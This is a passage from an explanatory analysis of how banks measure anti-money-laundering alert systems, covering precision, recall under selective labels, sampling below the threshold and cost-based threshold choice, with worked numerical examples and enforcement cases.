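| Corporate banking | 6% | 16% |
| Wealth management | 1% | 15% |
| Markets | 0.2% | 6% |

Retail banking looks 14 times as precise as wealth management by the first measure and about 1.5 times as precise by the second. Each sector had so few respondents that the exact values are unreliable, but the range is wide enough to make any single industry figure doubtful.

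It is therefore fair to say that about 95% of alerts at large banks led to no report around 2017, when monitoring was mostly rule-based. The DNB test data has a similar rate, 94%. The 95% figure is a poor guide to any particular bank, since the rates above range from 86% to 99.9%, and it doesn't apply to newer models. In the money-mule deployment described earlier, only about 11% of alerts were false by the end.

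### How prevalence determines precision

Bayes' rule connects precision to recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence. Suppose a bank scores N cases. The number of positives is N × prevalence, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its recall. The number of negatives is N × (1 − prevalence), and it flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate (FPR). Putting both into the definition of precision and cancelling N gives:

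precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

In setting A, true positives make up 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 of all transactions and false positives make up 0.999 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.0072, so precision is 0.0008 / 0.0080, or 10%.

The ratio of real to false alerts makes the effect easier to see:

TP / FP = (positives / negatives) × (recall / FPR)

At setting A, a positive is 111 times as likely as a negative to become an alert. The classifier is strong, but negatives outnumber positives 999 to 1, so false alerts still outnumber real ones nine to one.

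The next table keeps each setting's recall and false-positive rate fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision at setting A | Precision at setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 3% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the two settings would differ in precision by less than one percentage point. In production, they differ by 40 points, and A's analysts have eight times as many alerts to review.

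*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures how precision varies with the share of positive cases, using a detector applied to three pools of data, each tied to a type of US economic announcement. Precision was 100% in the pool where every case was positive, which was inevitable because a pool with no negatives can't produce a false alert. It was 91% in the pool where 82% of cases were positive, but only 18.3% in the pool where 10.5% were. The average precision of the first two pools, 95.5%, would have been a very poor estimate for the third.

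Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, close to the observed precision. But the calculation used the third pool's own recall and prevalence, which a bank would not know before deployment. The result confirms that the change in prevalence accounts for most of the fall, but it is weaker evidence of how well a bank could forecast it.

### Converting test-set precision to production precision

Precision measured on data with extra positives, such as the rebalanced test sets described earlier, needs converting before a bank can use it. If p is the precision in the test set, a the prevalence there and b the prevalence in production, then:

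production precision = p / (p + k(1 − p)), where k = a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))

The factor k is the ratio of negatives to positives in production divided by the same ratio in the test set. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) uses this factor to restate precision at a fixed reference prevalence, which makes results from datasets with different class mixes easier to compare. *Classifier comparison using precision* (2016) recalculates precision from recall, specificity and population prevalence, and applies the method to an eye disease caused by diabetes.

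Suppose a test set contains 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. Setting A flags 800 of the positives and about 7 of the negatives, for a precision of 99.1%. Here k is 999, so each false alert in the test corresponds to 999 in production, and the formula gives a production precision of 10%.

This example also shows that a few false alerts can greatly change the converted precision. The test could easily have produced 5 or 10 false alerts by chance. With 5, the test precision would have been 99.4% and the converted precision 14%. With 10, they would have been 98.8% and 7%. With none, the formula would return 100% for any prevalence. To estimate precision at a low prevalence, researchers need many negatives in the test set, even if they have few positives.

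A bank also has to estimate the production prevalence. When positives are very rare, precision is almost proportional to prevalence, so if the true prevalence were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, setting A's precision would be 5.3%.

The formula also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the test as in production. The test's positives must be as hard to catch as production's, and its negatives must resemble production's. The second condition often fails because of where the test's negatives came from. For instance, the results of Eddin and colleagues' triage model imply a precision of roughly 12% at a prevalence of just under 3%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the formula gives about 0.4%, but this would be a meaningless forecast for a model that scored all of a bank's accounts. The negatives in the test had all looked odd enough to trigger a rule, and most ordinary accounts would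 be much easier to dismiss.

The error can go the other way if a researcher builds the negative class from customers with steady salaries and regular bills, and leaves out cash-heavy shops, charities that send money abroad and people who have just sold a house. The model would then raise few false alerts in the test and many in production. Adjusting for prevalence cannot correct this, because the test doesn't show how the model treats the omitted customers.

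### Measuring precision in production

Banks can calculate precision from reviewed alerts alone, so the Dutch Banking Association says it is usually the only metric they can measure directly in production.

Banks can also closely estimate the false-positive rate. Because nearly all transactions are negative, dividing setting A's 7,200 false alerts by all 1,000,000 transactions gives 0.72%, the same rounded result as dividing by the 999,000 negatives. The rate is useful for forecasting the number of alerts, but a bank can't use it to work out how many real cases it found.

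Before a model goes live, a bank can estimate its precision by having analysts review a sample of the cases that would become alerts, a method called above-the-line sampling. Samples are often small because analysts' time is scarce. If 10 of 100 sampled alerts are worth investigating, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 5% to 18%. According to the association, reviewers also often check sampled cases more quickly than production alerts, for example without contacting the client, so the two sets of labels may not be comparable.

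Chance also affects precision in production when real cases are few. The community bank with nine SARs might have filed five or thirteen in another year with the same system and the same amount of crime. Precision measured over a single month at such a bank would be almost entirely noise. The Dutch Banking Association recommends assessing effectiveness over longer periods, such as a year.

Precision measured this way shows how often the bank's own analysts agree with the alerts. In a survey described by Corporate Compliance Insights, an online trade publication, 71% of participants said they did not know how many of their suspicious-activity reports were false positives.

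### How precision can rise while detection gets worse

The simplest way to raise precision is to raise the threshold. Moving from A to B raises precision from 10% to 50% but misses 300 more real cases. If a bank flagged only the transaction with the highest score, and that transaction were suspicious, precision would be 100% but the bank would miss the other 999 real cases. Analysts never see the missed cases, so precision doesn't reflect them.

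A bank can also raise precision by concentrating on crimes that are easy to recognise. Suppose 2,000 of setting A's alerts come from a model that looks for networks of shell companies, and 60 of them are real. The other 6,000 alerts contain 740 real cases. Switching off the shell-company model would raise overall precision from 10% to 12.3%, but the bank would miss all 60 cases if nothing else caught them. Aiming for higher precision would also discourage searches for unfamiliar schemes. The Dutch Banking Association notes that models which look for unusual behaviour, without examples of known laundering to learn from, generally produce more false positives. In EY's survey, markets businesses commonly went a whole year without an alert that led to a SAR. A banking group could raise its precision by no longer monitoring these businesses, although some laundering may well pass through them.

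Precision counts every case equally, even though some take much more work than others. One community bank in GAO's sample spent less than two hours on each of its reports about structuring, the splitting of cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Another spent about 80 hours on each of two reports about possible fraud involving older customers. A team under pressure to improve its yield therefore has a reason to prefer structuring cases.

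Precision can rise without any change in the alerts if analysts file reports more readily. According to Thomson Reuters' *Suspicious Activity Reports 2023* (2023), a thinly supported SAR carries no regulatory risk, whereas failing to report can bring heavy penalties. Greg Baer, testifying to the US Congress for the banking industry, similarly said that compliance officers have powerful incentives to file "defensive" SARs (*Greg Baer Testimony*, 2017). Both sources have an interest in the matter, since banks would like lighter reporting duties and Thomson Reuters sells compliance products. But the filing figures in an earlier GAO review are consistent with this account. SARs from US depository institutions rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007. Regulators, police and banks attributed the increase mainly to automated monitoring and to enforcement actions against a few institutions,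 which prompted others to look more closely at their clients.

Defensive filing can hide a model's decline. Suppose setting B's model deteriorates and its 1,000 alerts contain 400 real cases instead of 500. After a competitor receives a large fine that year, B's analysts start to report half of the false alerts as a precaution. The bank now records 400 + 300 = 700 reported alerts and a precision of 70%, up from 50%, even though the model catches 100 fewer real cases. The number of SARs has also risen, so tracking it would not reveal the problem.

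Changes in the law can also affect recorded precision. Dutch banks currently report unusual activity, but from July 2027 they will report suspicious activity instead, under the EU's AML regulation. If analysts judge fewer alerts suspicious than they now judge unusual, recorded precision will fall even at banks whose models have not changed.

Crime rates also affect precision. Thomson Reuters links a rise in suspected fraud against US government programmes to the widespread abuse of pandemic relief. If a similar rise doubled the prevalence in the running example to 0.2%, setting A's precision would increase from 10% to 18% at the same recall and false-positive rate. The bank would also miss 400 cases instead of 200.

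## Recall, and how to estimate it when most cases are never reviewed

Recall is the share of positives that become alerts:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

In the running example, setting A catches 800 of the 1,000 positives and setting B catches 500, so their recalls are 80% and 50%. A recall figure means little without the number of alerts needed to reach it, because false positives don't appear in the formula. A bank could reach 100% by flagging every transaction, and flagging a random tenth of them would give about 10%. Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, because every existing alert stays an alert.

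True positives equal precision times the number of alerts, so the formula can also take this form:

recall = (precision × alerts) / positives

For setting A, that is 10% × 8,000 / 1,000. A bank that reviews its alerts knows the numerator. The denominator includes positives that nobody has reviewed, and few of these are discovered without a review. Victims of card fraud usually complain, but money laundering has no direct victims, as Jensen and Iosifidis point out, so it can stay hidden for longer.

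A bank can sometimes compare the recall of two settings without knowing the total number of laundering cases. If it runs setting A, reviews the 8,000 alerts and finds 800 real cases, 500 of which setting B would also have caught, then B's recall is 62.5% of A's. The same method works for two different models if analysts review the alerts of both. This can be enough to choose between them, but it doesn't show whether either one catches most of the laundering.

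### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the general form of this difficulty. One of its examples is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them, so the recorded outcomes come from people whom judges thought safe enough to release. Those people are not a random sample of defendants, and the judges may have relied on information missing from the data.

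The method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, then removes those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. If the two judges see similar defendants, an evaluator can compare the model's failure rate with the stricter judge's. In transaction monitoring, the nearest equivalent to the lenient judge is the lowest threshold the bank has ever used. A bank that has run A can find out what B would catch, but a bank that has only run B can't find out what A would catch. Neither bank knows about the 200 positives below A's threshold.

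Medicine has an older version of this problem, called verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients receive the definitive examination and they aren't chosen at random. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart conditions from ECGs, links this bias to selective labels. The medical case is closer to a bank's position than bail is, because laundering, like a disease, usually stays unconfirmed until somebody investigates.

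The resulting error tends to make the bank's recall look too high. If the bank calculated recall from reviewed alerts alone, it would get 100% at any threshold, since an alert can't be a false negative. A bank also learns of some misses through staff tips or police requests. Suppose these reveal a quarter of all misses. At setting A, the bank would know of 50 misses, and its recorded recall would be 800/850, or 94%. At setting B, it would know of 125 and record 80%. Both figures would rise if staff stopped passing on tips.

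A model's recall on labeled positives is an unbiased estimate of its recall on all positives if labels are missing at random, but laundering that is hard to detect is also less likely to get a label. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tests a real-time detection system on simulated payments that reproduce this pattern. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive versions of a scheme receive one about half as often as standard versions.

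Suppose half the criminal payments are evasive, and a model catches 90% of the standard ones and 40% of the evasive ones. Its true recall is 65%, but its measured recall would be 73% because two-thirds of the labelled payments would be standard. The test data in *KONTOGRAPH* also held only 44 confirmed positives, so catching one more would raise measured recall by over two percentage points.

### Partial recall

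D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the one it is meant to improve. A bank that replaces its rules with a machine-learning model is in this position, because most of the positives it knows about are ones that the rules found. A common test is to check how many of the bank's past SARs the new model would also have flagged. The Dutch Banking Association calls this partial recall:

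partial recall = past SARs that the new model flags / all past SARs

The *Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, defines recall over "all known instances of suspicious activity". This makes recall possible to calculate, but a reader who overlooks the word "known" could mistake the result for recall over all suspicious activity, including cases nobody has identified.

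The difference can reverse a comparison. Suppose the bank's old rules caught 400 of the 1,000 positives, and the bank reported exactly those 400.

| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 400 that the rules found | 400 | 300 |
| Caught, of the 600 that the rules missed | 0 | 500 |
| True recall | 40% | 80% |
| Partial recall | 100% | 75% |

The new model catches twice as many real cases as the old rules but has a lower partial recall. The rules score 100% because partial recall is measured here against only the cases they found, so a new model can at most match them. The 500 cases that only the new model found appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator. A model that copied the rules would have a partial recall of 100% and a true recall of 40%. If the new model had been in place first, the rules would have had a partial recall of 300/800, or 37.5%.

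Partial recall also penalises a model for not flagging activity that the bank should never have reported. The Wolfsberg Group recommends rating the quality of past SARs, so that defensive filings count less than well-founded ones, and then checking the quality of those that the new system misses. A miss may be harmless if the bank confirms that another control would catch the case, or if newer customer data explain behaviour that once looked suspicious. The group also suggests that experts rate a sample of the alerts that only the new system raises, so that the system gets some credit for new finds.

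This advice is sensible, but a bank that wants to launch its new model has a motive to rate the missed SARs as poor. The ratings would be more credible if the missed SARs were mixed with others and the raters didn't know which system had found each one. The missed SARs are worth reading in any case, because if most of the 100 in the example concern the same scheme, the bank has found a specific gap it can fix before launch.

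### The "no SAR left behind" standard

Requiring 100% partial recall means that a new system must catch everything the old one caught. The Dutch Banking Association, in its August 2026 white paper, rejects this "no SAR left behind" standard as unrealistic. It expects any detection system to miss some cases, including some for which the old system produced a SAR. It instead requires the new system to show a net improvement, such as more SARs in total, fewer false positives, or, at comparable or better efficiency, fewer missed cases worth investigating.

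The association is right to reject the standard. The only sure way to keep every old SAR is to keep the old rules running, along with all their false alerts. In the example above, the standard would also block a model that doubles the number of real cases caught. But the association's three examples of improvement are not equally convincing, because defensive filing alone would satisfy the first, and a model that detects less than the old rules could satisfy the second. The association guards against this in the same passage by asking for improvements in both effectiveness and efficiency, and across individual laundering risks.

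The association also says that banks don't have to run the old and new systems side by side by default, provided everyone involved agrees beforehand what evidence will count. The Wolfsberg Group likewise prefers to test a new model on historical data. Such a test can be fast, but it reveals cases the old rules missed only if analysts review the alerts that those rules never raised. Otherwise, the bank can measure only partial recall. Both groups represent banks, which would save money on shorter tests, and neither sets supervisory rules.

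### Recall in two stages

With a triage model, a bank can lose a positive at two stages, when the rules raise no alert or when the model closes one:

overall recall = rule recall × triage recall

If the rules catch 90% of positives and the triage model keeps 95% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. Out of 1,000 positives, the rules miss 100 and the triage model closes 45 of the other 900. This holds even if the two stages' errors aren't independent, because triage recall is measured only on the positives that the rules caught.

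The bank can estimate the triage model's 95% recall from past alert reviews. The 90% share of laundering cases that reach the model is much harder to estimate. If that share were really 50%, overall recall with the same model would be 47.5%.

The 2021 study by Eddin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the software company Feedzai, is an early example of measuring triage recall. Their alerts covered about a year and 400,000 accounts. They trained models on the oldest 60% of the data, used the next 10% to choose among 50 candidates, and tested on the most recent 30%, so that the test resembled real use on future alerts. They compared models by recall at a 20% false-positive rate, where a model keeps one in five false alerts.

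The best model that used only each account's own activity had a recall close to 80%. Adding counterparty counts for each account and its neighbours raised recall by 11.6 percentage points. Adding only links to known suspicious accounts raised it by 13.4 points, and adding both raised it by 15.5 points.

To use the links fully, a bank must know by the next day which accounts were suspicious, but investigations take longer than that. In a test with labels delayed by seven days, the links improved recall by at most 6.4 points, and they added nothing once the model had the counterparty counts. The realistic result is therefore about 91%, which still supports the paper's headline figure of over 90%.

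If the rules caught half of the bank's suspicious accounts, a triage recall of 91% would mean an overall recall of about 46%. The 20% false-positive rate is suitable only for triage, because a model that scored every transaction in the running example would raise nearly 200,000 false alerts at that rate.

Once a triage model is in use, the alerts it closes no longer get a full review, so the selective-labels problem returns. *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), by Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, describes a bank that handles this by checking a sample of automatically closed alerts and tracking the percentage closed by mistake.

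The percentage of closed alerts that are positive can be very small even when the triage model misses a substantial share of real cases. Suppose 10,000 alerts contain 300 positives, and the model keeps 270 of them while closing 80% of the 9,700 false alerts. It closes 7,790 alerts in all, and only 30 of these, or 0.4%, are positive. But those 30 are 10% of the real cases that the bank's rules had found.

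The time a triage model saves may let the bank loosen its rules. If looser rules caught 95% of positives and the triage model still kept 95% of those, overall recall would be just over 90%, slightly more than the original rules caught without triage. But the additional cases would probably be less obvious, so the triage model might keep fewer of them.

### Random sampling below the line

To find out what a model misses, analysts have to review a sample of cases that scored below the threshold, which is called below-the-line sampling. Recall also depends on the number of true positives among the alerts. If nobody has reviewed a new model's alerts yet, analysts can estimate that number by reviewing a sample of them, which is called above-the-line sampling.

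At setting A, 992,000 transactions lie below the threshold and 200 of them are positive, or about one in 5,000. A random sample of 5,000 of these transactions would contain about one positive. Each positive in the sample represents 992,000 / 5,000, or about 198, positives below the threshold.

Suppose the analysts find no positives in a sample of 5,000 of the 992,000 transactions below the threshold. If a share q of those 992,000 were positive, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^5,000, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Since 0.06% of 992,000 is about 595, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 595 misses. With 800 positives caught, recall could be as low as 800 / 1,395, or 57%.

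The next table gives the same calculation for other results, along with how often each would occur if the true recall were 80%.

| Positives found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | Lowest compatible recall (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% | 57% |
| 1 | 37% | 80% | 46% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% | 39% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% | 34% |

The bank is almost as likely to get an estimate of 100% as the correct 80%. To estimate recall to within about five percentage points, it would have to review roughly 160,000 transactions, 20 times the number of alerts at setting A. The Dutch Banking Association therefore considers simple random sampling impractical in many cases for models that generate alerts. Simple random sampling works better for triage models. In the earlier example, about one closed alert in 260 was positive, so a sample of 1,000 closed alerts would contain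 about four positives.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter much more when real cases are this rare. If they wrongly judged one innocent transaction in 1,000 to be suspicious, a sample of 5,000 would produce about six apparent misses instead of one, and the estimated recall would fall to 40%.

### Sampling near the threshold

Analysts will find more missed cases if they concentrate on transactions just below the threshold. The results mainly help them decide whether the threshold is too high. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes an example at U.S. Bank, which had capped the number of alerts from the six monitoring queries that produced the most. From 2007, the bank had investigators review samples of the activity immediately below its alert limits. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the sampled transactions reviewed over the past year had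 led to a SAR.

Few banks get that yield from their ordinary alerts, so the test was strong evidence that the caps were too tight. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the caps, which let it manage with about 30 investigators. A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that suppressed alerts had kept the bank from reporting over $318 million in suspicious activity, and the bank filed 1,528 late SARs.

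The 50% applies only to activity just under the caps, so it can't be used on its own to estimate recall. Applying it to every transaction the bank never reviewed would imply that half of them were suspicious. To estimate recall, the bank also has to sample activity further below the caps and weight each group by its size, a method called stratified sampling.

In the running example, suppose the 10,000 transactions just below A's threshold contain 100 of the 200 misses, and the other 982,000 contain the remaining 100. The bank reviews 2,500 transactions from each group. Each positive found in the first group then represents 10,000 / 2,500 = 4 transactions, and each one found in the second represents 982,000 / 2,500, or about 393.

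The bank would expect to find 25 positives in the near group and would have a 78% chance of finding none in the far group. If it found none there, it would estimate 100 misses and a recall of 89%. A single positive in the far group would raise the estimate to 493 misses and lower the estimated recall to 62%. If the bank forgot the weights and treated all 5,000 reviews as one random sample, it would estimate 4,960 misses from the 25 positives, and a recall of 14%.

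Splitting the reviews equally gives no more reliable an estimate of total misses than a simple random sample of 5,000, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the far group. The most reliable split would put about 4,500 of the 5,000 reviews in the far group. A bank might find that hard to justify to its analysts, who would typically review all 4,500 and find one positive or none.

*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to shrink a simulated AML benchmark, so that testing large language models on it costs less. It keeps every illicit transaction, samples the innocent ones from groups based on their scores and difficulty, and weights each transaction by one divided by its chance of selection. No illicit transactions are left out, so recall has no sampling error. A bank can't select its illicit transactions this way because it doesn't know which ones they are.

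The paper also warns that precision and F1 may be biased in small samples, because they are ratios of estimated quantities. A bank's recall estimates have the same problem. If the bank in the running example drew many random samples of 5,000, its recall estimates would average about 83%, three points too high.

### Extrapolating from scores

A bank can also estimate how many positives it misses from how the share of positives falls with the score. In the running example, 50% of transactions above B's threshold are positive, compared with 4.3% of those between the two thresholds and 1% of the group just below A's threshold. The bank could fit a curve to these percentages and extend it to the other 982,000 transactions.

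The recall estimate depends on very small differences at the far end of the curve. If 0.01% of the remaining transactions are positive, recall is about 80%, but if 0.05% are positive, it is about 58%. Curves with either rate could fit the observed shares equally well.

Another option is to add up the model's scores for all transactions below the threshold. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the total is the expected number of misses. But if the bank trained the model with every unreviewed transaction labelled negative, any suspicious ones among them were mislabelled, so the scores are probably too low. The total would then be too low as well.

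*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions under which a single estimate is possible. First, among cases with the same recorded data, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to the true answer. Second, each kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations can mislead if the evaluator ignores a failure of the first condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second is rarely a reasonable assumption, because some cases look so clear to the people deciding that those cases never get a label.

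A bank that alerts purely on a score meets the first condition, because the score depends only on recorded data. It fails the second, because transactions below the threshold have no chance of review. If some of its labels come from staff tips, it may fail the first as well, since a cashier may have noticed something that the data don't show. Random sampling below the threshold meets both conditions by design, so some of it is worth doing even though it finds little laundering.

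Extrapolation is least reliable for schemes that the model can't recognise. A curve based on detected cases describes launderers who behave at least somewhat like those the bank already catches. If a scheme leaves no trace in the data the model uses, its transactions will be scattered among ordinary ones, and no curve will reveal them. The Dutch Banking Association calls extrapolation from near-threshold samples promising, but says it relies on statistical assumptions and needs further work.

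### Recall by type of laundering and by value

Even when recall is known exactly, two models with the same overall recall can miss very different transactions. The next example compares two such models, with the 1,000 positives divided into three types. Recall by value is the total value of the positives that became alerts divided by the total value of all positives. For simplicity, every transaction of a given type has the same value.

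| | Positives | Value of each | Model 1 catches | Model 2 catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured cash deposits | 600 | €9,000 | 540 | 470 |
| Money-mule transfers | 300 | €2,000 | 250 | 240 |
| Shell-company payments | 100 | €500,000 | 10 | 90 |
| **Recall by number** | | | 80% | 80% |
| **Recall by value** | | | 18.5% | 88.8% |

Model 1 misses 90% of the shell-company payments, but these are only a tenth of all positives, so its strong results on cash deposits offset the misses in its overall recall. A criminal group that learned of the gap could switch entirely to shell-company payments.

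The Dutch Banking Association warns that recall treats all missed cases as equally important, and recommends checking that no single laundering risk is over-represented among them. Analysts have to assign each missed case to a risk type by hand. A bank can often identify an alert's type from the features that contributed most to its score, but a missed case has a low score because the model didn't detect the relevant behaviour.

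Recall by type is often estimated from very few cases. If a bank knows of ten cases of some type and its model catches eight, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 44% to 97%. If it knows of none, recall for that type is undefined. The association suggests checking whether the model has any features that relate to the risk. Having none is a clear warning, though having some doesn't prove that the model would detect anything.

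Recall by value can also differ sharply from recall by number in practice. U.S. Bank's review of its past monitoring led to more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million. The suppressed alerts accounted for roughly three-quarters of those SARs but less than half of the money.

Value is also an imperfect measure of harm. One very large case can dominate the result, and money that passes through five accounts at the same bank may count five times. Terrorist financing can involve small sums, so a model could miss every such transfer and still have a recall by value of over 99%. Recall by value is also harder to estimate from a sample, because the estimate can depend heavily on whether the sample includes a large payment.

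## The unequal costs of false alerts and missed cases

Choosing between settings A and B means deciding whether catching 300 more real cases is worth 6,700 more false alerts. Precision and recall describe that trade-off but don't show whether it is worthwhile. That depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which differs between the bank and everyone else.

### Who pays for each error

| Who bears the cost | False alert | Missed case |
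|---|---|---|
| The bank | Analysts' time, lost customers | Penalties, late reports, limits on growth |
| Customers and the public | Questions, delays and closed accounts for innocent people | Crime that continues, and its victims |
| Police and financial intelligence units | Weak reports to sift, if the bank reports the alert | Lost leads |

Analysts close most false alerts after a review, so the bank loses only the time the review takes. At an hour per alert, the assumption in the Rwandan mobile-money study, setting A's 7,000 extra alerts would occupy about four analysts for a year, and the 16 million alerts that 19 US banks reviewed in 2017 would have occupied about 9,000. The 9,000 figure is probably too high because a first check often takes only minutes, but no better public count exists.

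The harm to customers is harder to measure, partly because US law forbids banks to disclose that they have filed a report. Few of the customer relationships that Swiss institutions ended after filing a report involved cases that went to prosecutors that year. Some of the other customers were probably innocent, though not necessarily all. A phone call to the customer might clear up some false alerts before they do damage. According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, US regulators reminded banks in September 2026 that they may ask customers about a transaction's purpose and may tell them that a restriction relates to suspected fraud.

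Closing accounts can also cause the bank legal trouble. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), a review by another law firm, describes reported subpoenas to banks for the names of people they had allegedly "debanked" and the reasons. The review does not link those closures to false alerts, but a bank can no longer assume that it can exclude a customer without consequences.

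The largest recent figures for missed cases come from Bank of America, which failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Penalizes Bank of America More Than $1.21 Billion* (2026), a news summary of the US Treasury's announcement. Over $1 billion of this involved priority risks such as fraud and Chinese money-laundering networks. These sums measure the value of the transactions rather than the harm done, because some of the activity may have been lawful and some of the crimes would have happened even if the bank had reported every payment.

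FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America in October 2026. Wiseman and Amiri (2026) explain in *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* that this includes a $750 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. The bank also settled separate sanctions claims for $11.6 million, and it must work with a third party to search its past transactions for suspicious activity that it missed.

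### The threshold that minimises cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows how to derive a threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alert, C_FN the cost of a missed case, and p the probability that a given case is positive. For now, let correct decisions cost nothing.

If the bank raises an alert, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Raising the alert is therefore cheaper when

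(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If the cost ratio is the number of false alerts judged as bad as one missed case, the threshold is 1 / (1 + cost ratio). A ratio of 1, which is built into accuracy, gives a threshold of 50%. A ratio of 99 gives 1%. Balanced accuracy has a ratio of 999 in the running example, which gives 0.1%, the same as the prevalence, so a bank that maximised it would review every transaction that was riskier than average. (F1 has a cost ratio built in too, and it changes with the model's own performance.)

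If a missed case costs r times as much as a false alert, the total cost of errors, measured in false alerts, is 7,200 + 200r at setting A and 500 + 500r at setting B. The two are equal when r is 6,700 / 300, or about 22. A is better above that value and B below it. When the two are equal, an alert is worth raising if the probability that it is a true case exceeds 4.3%, which is also the precision of the 7,000 alerts that A adds.

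A and B can tie even when another threshold is better than both. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring of those 7,000 alerts contain 200 real cases, and the other 5,000 contain 100. At a ratio of 22, the first group is well worth reviewing, with 9 false alerts per real case, but the second isn't, with 49. A threshold between the two groups would be better than either A or B by the equivalent of about 2,700 false alerts.

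Correct alerts also take work, since someone has to investigate and report them. Elkan's general formula allows a cost for all four cells of the confusion matrix. If real and false alerts took the same time to review, the break-even ratio would rise only from 22 to 23. But real cases usually take longer. If a false alert took one hour and a real one 20, A's extra alerts would take 12,700 hours (6,700 for the false ones and 6,000 for the real ones), and a miss would have to be as bad as 42 hours of review to justify them.

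The same formula can also give different answers for the bank and for society. Suppose a false alert costs the bank €50 in staff time, and one false alert in 100 leads the bank to close an innocent customer's account, which costs that customer €2,000. The bank would count €50 per false alert, while the cost to society would average €70. A would then be the better choice for the bank if a miss cost it more than about €1,120, and for society if a miss cost more than about €1,560. The cost of a miss can differ too, because a fraud victim's loss enters the bank's calculation only if the bank has to compensate the victim or expects a penalty.

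### Net benefit

People who disagree about the cost ratio can still compare models if they see the results over a range of ratios. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, developed a measure called net benefit for this purpose, to help doctors judge whether a prediction model is worth using. For N scored cases,

net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The formula adds up the true positives and subtracts the false positives, converted into the same unit. At a cost ratio of 50, 50 false alerts cancel out one real case. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero. The next table multiplies net benefit by the 1,000,000 transactions in the running example to express it as a number of real cases.

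| Cost ratio | Setting A | Setting B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −640 | 400 | B |
| 10 | 80 | 450 | B |
| 22.3 | 478 | 478 | Equal |
| 50 | 656 | 490 | A |
| 100 | 728 | 495 | A |

At a ratio of 50, running A is as good as catching 656 real cases with no false alerts. At a ratio of 5, A is worse than no monitoring, because its false alerts cost more than its detections are worth. A's net benefit varies much more across the table, so a bank unsure of its cost ratio risks more by choosing A if the true ratio is very low.

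Net benefit appeals to banks mainly because its formula doesn't include false negatives. Analysts can calculate it from reviewed alerts and the number of transactions scored, without knowing how much laundering they missed, so they avoid the sampling problems that make recall hard to estimate. It ranks settings in the same order as expected cost, because the total number of positives is the same for every setting. The labels on reviewed alerts still have to be right, and a high net benefit doesn't rule out a large amount of undetected laundering.

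### Putting the rule into practice

A single cost ratio does not reflect large differences between cases. The bank can account for these by estimating C_FN for each case and using it in the formula. Suppose a false alert costs €50 and a miss does harm worth 10% of the payment. An alert would then be justified at a probability of only 0.1% for a €500,000 shell-company payment and 20% for a €2,000 money-mule transfer. But a bank that relied on value alone would overlook small transfers to terrorists. It could set a minimum cost for a miss in each category of crime, though the right minimum is a matter of judgement.

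The harm from laundering is hard to price. Laundering helps criminals keep the proceeds of crimes that have usually already happened, and a report prevents further harm only if someone acts on it. If law enforcement followed up 4% of reports, the median rate in the US bank survey, A's 300 extra reports would lead to about 12 inquiries, one for every 560 extra false alerts. This estimate excludes reports that investigators use without contacting the bank.

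A bank's choice implies a cost for a missed case even if the bank never states one. If it could run A but chooses B, and a false alert costs €50, it is acting as though a miss costs less than about €1,120. Stating a range is more honest and often sufficient. If managers and supervisors agree that a miss is between 50 and 500 times as bad as a false alert, A is better throughout the range, and they don't need to settle on a number. If their range is 10 to 50, they should state that the choice depends on the value they pick.

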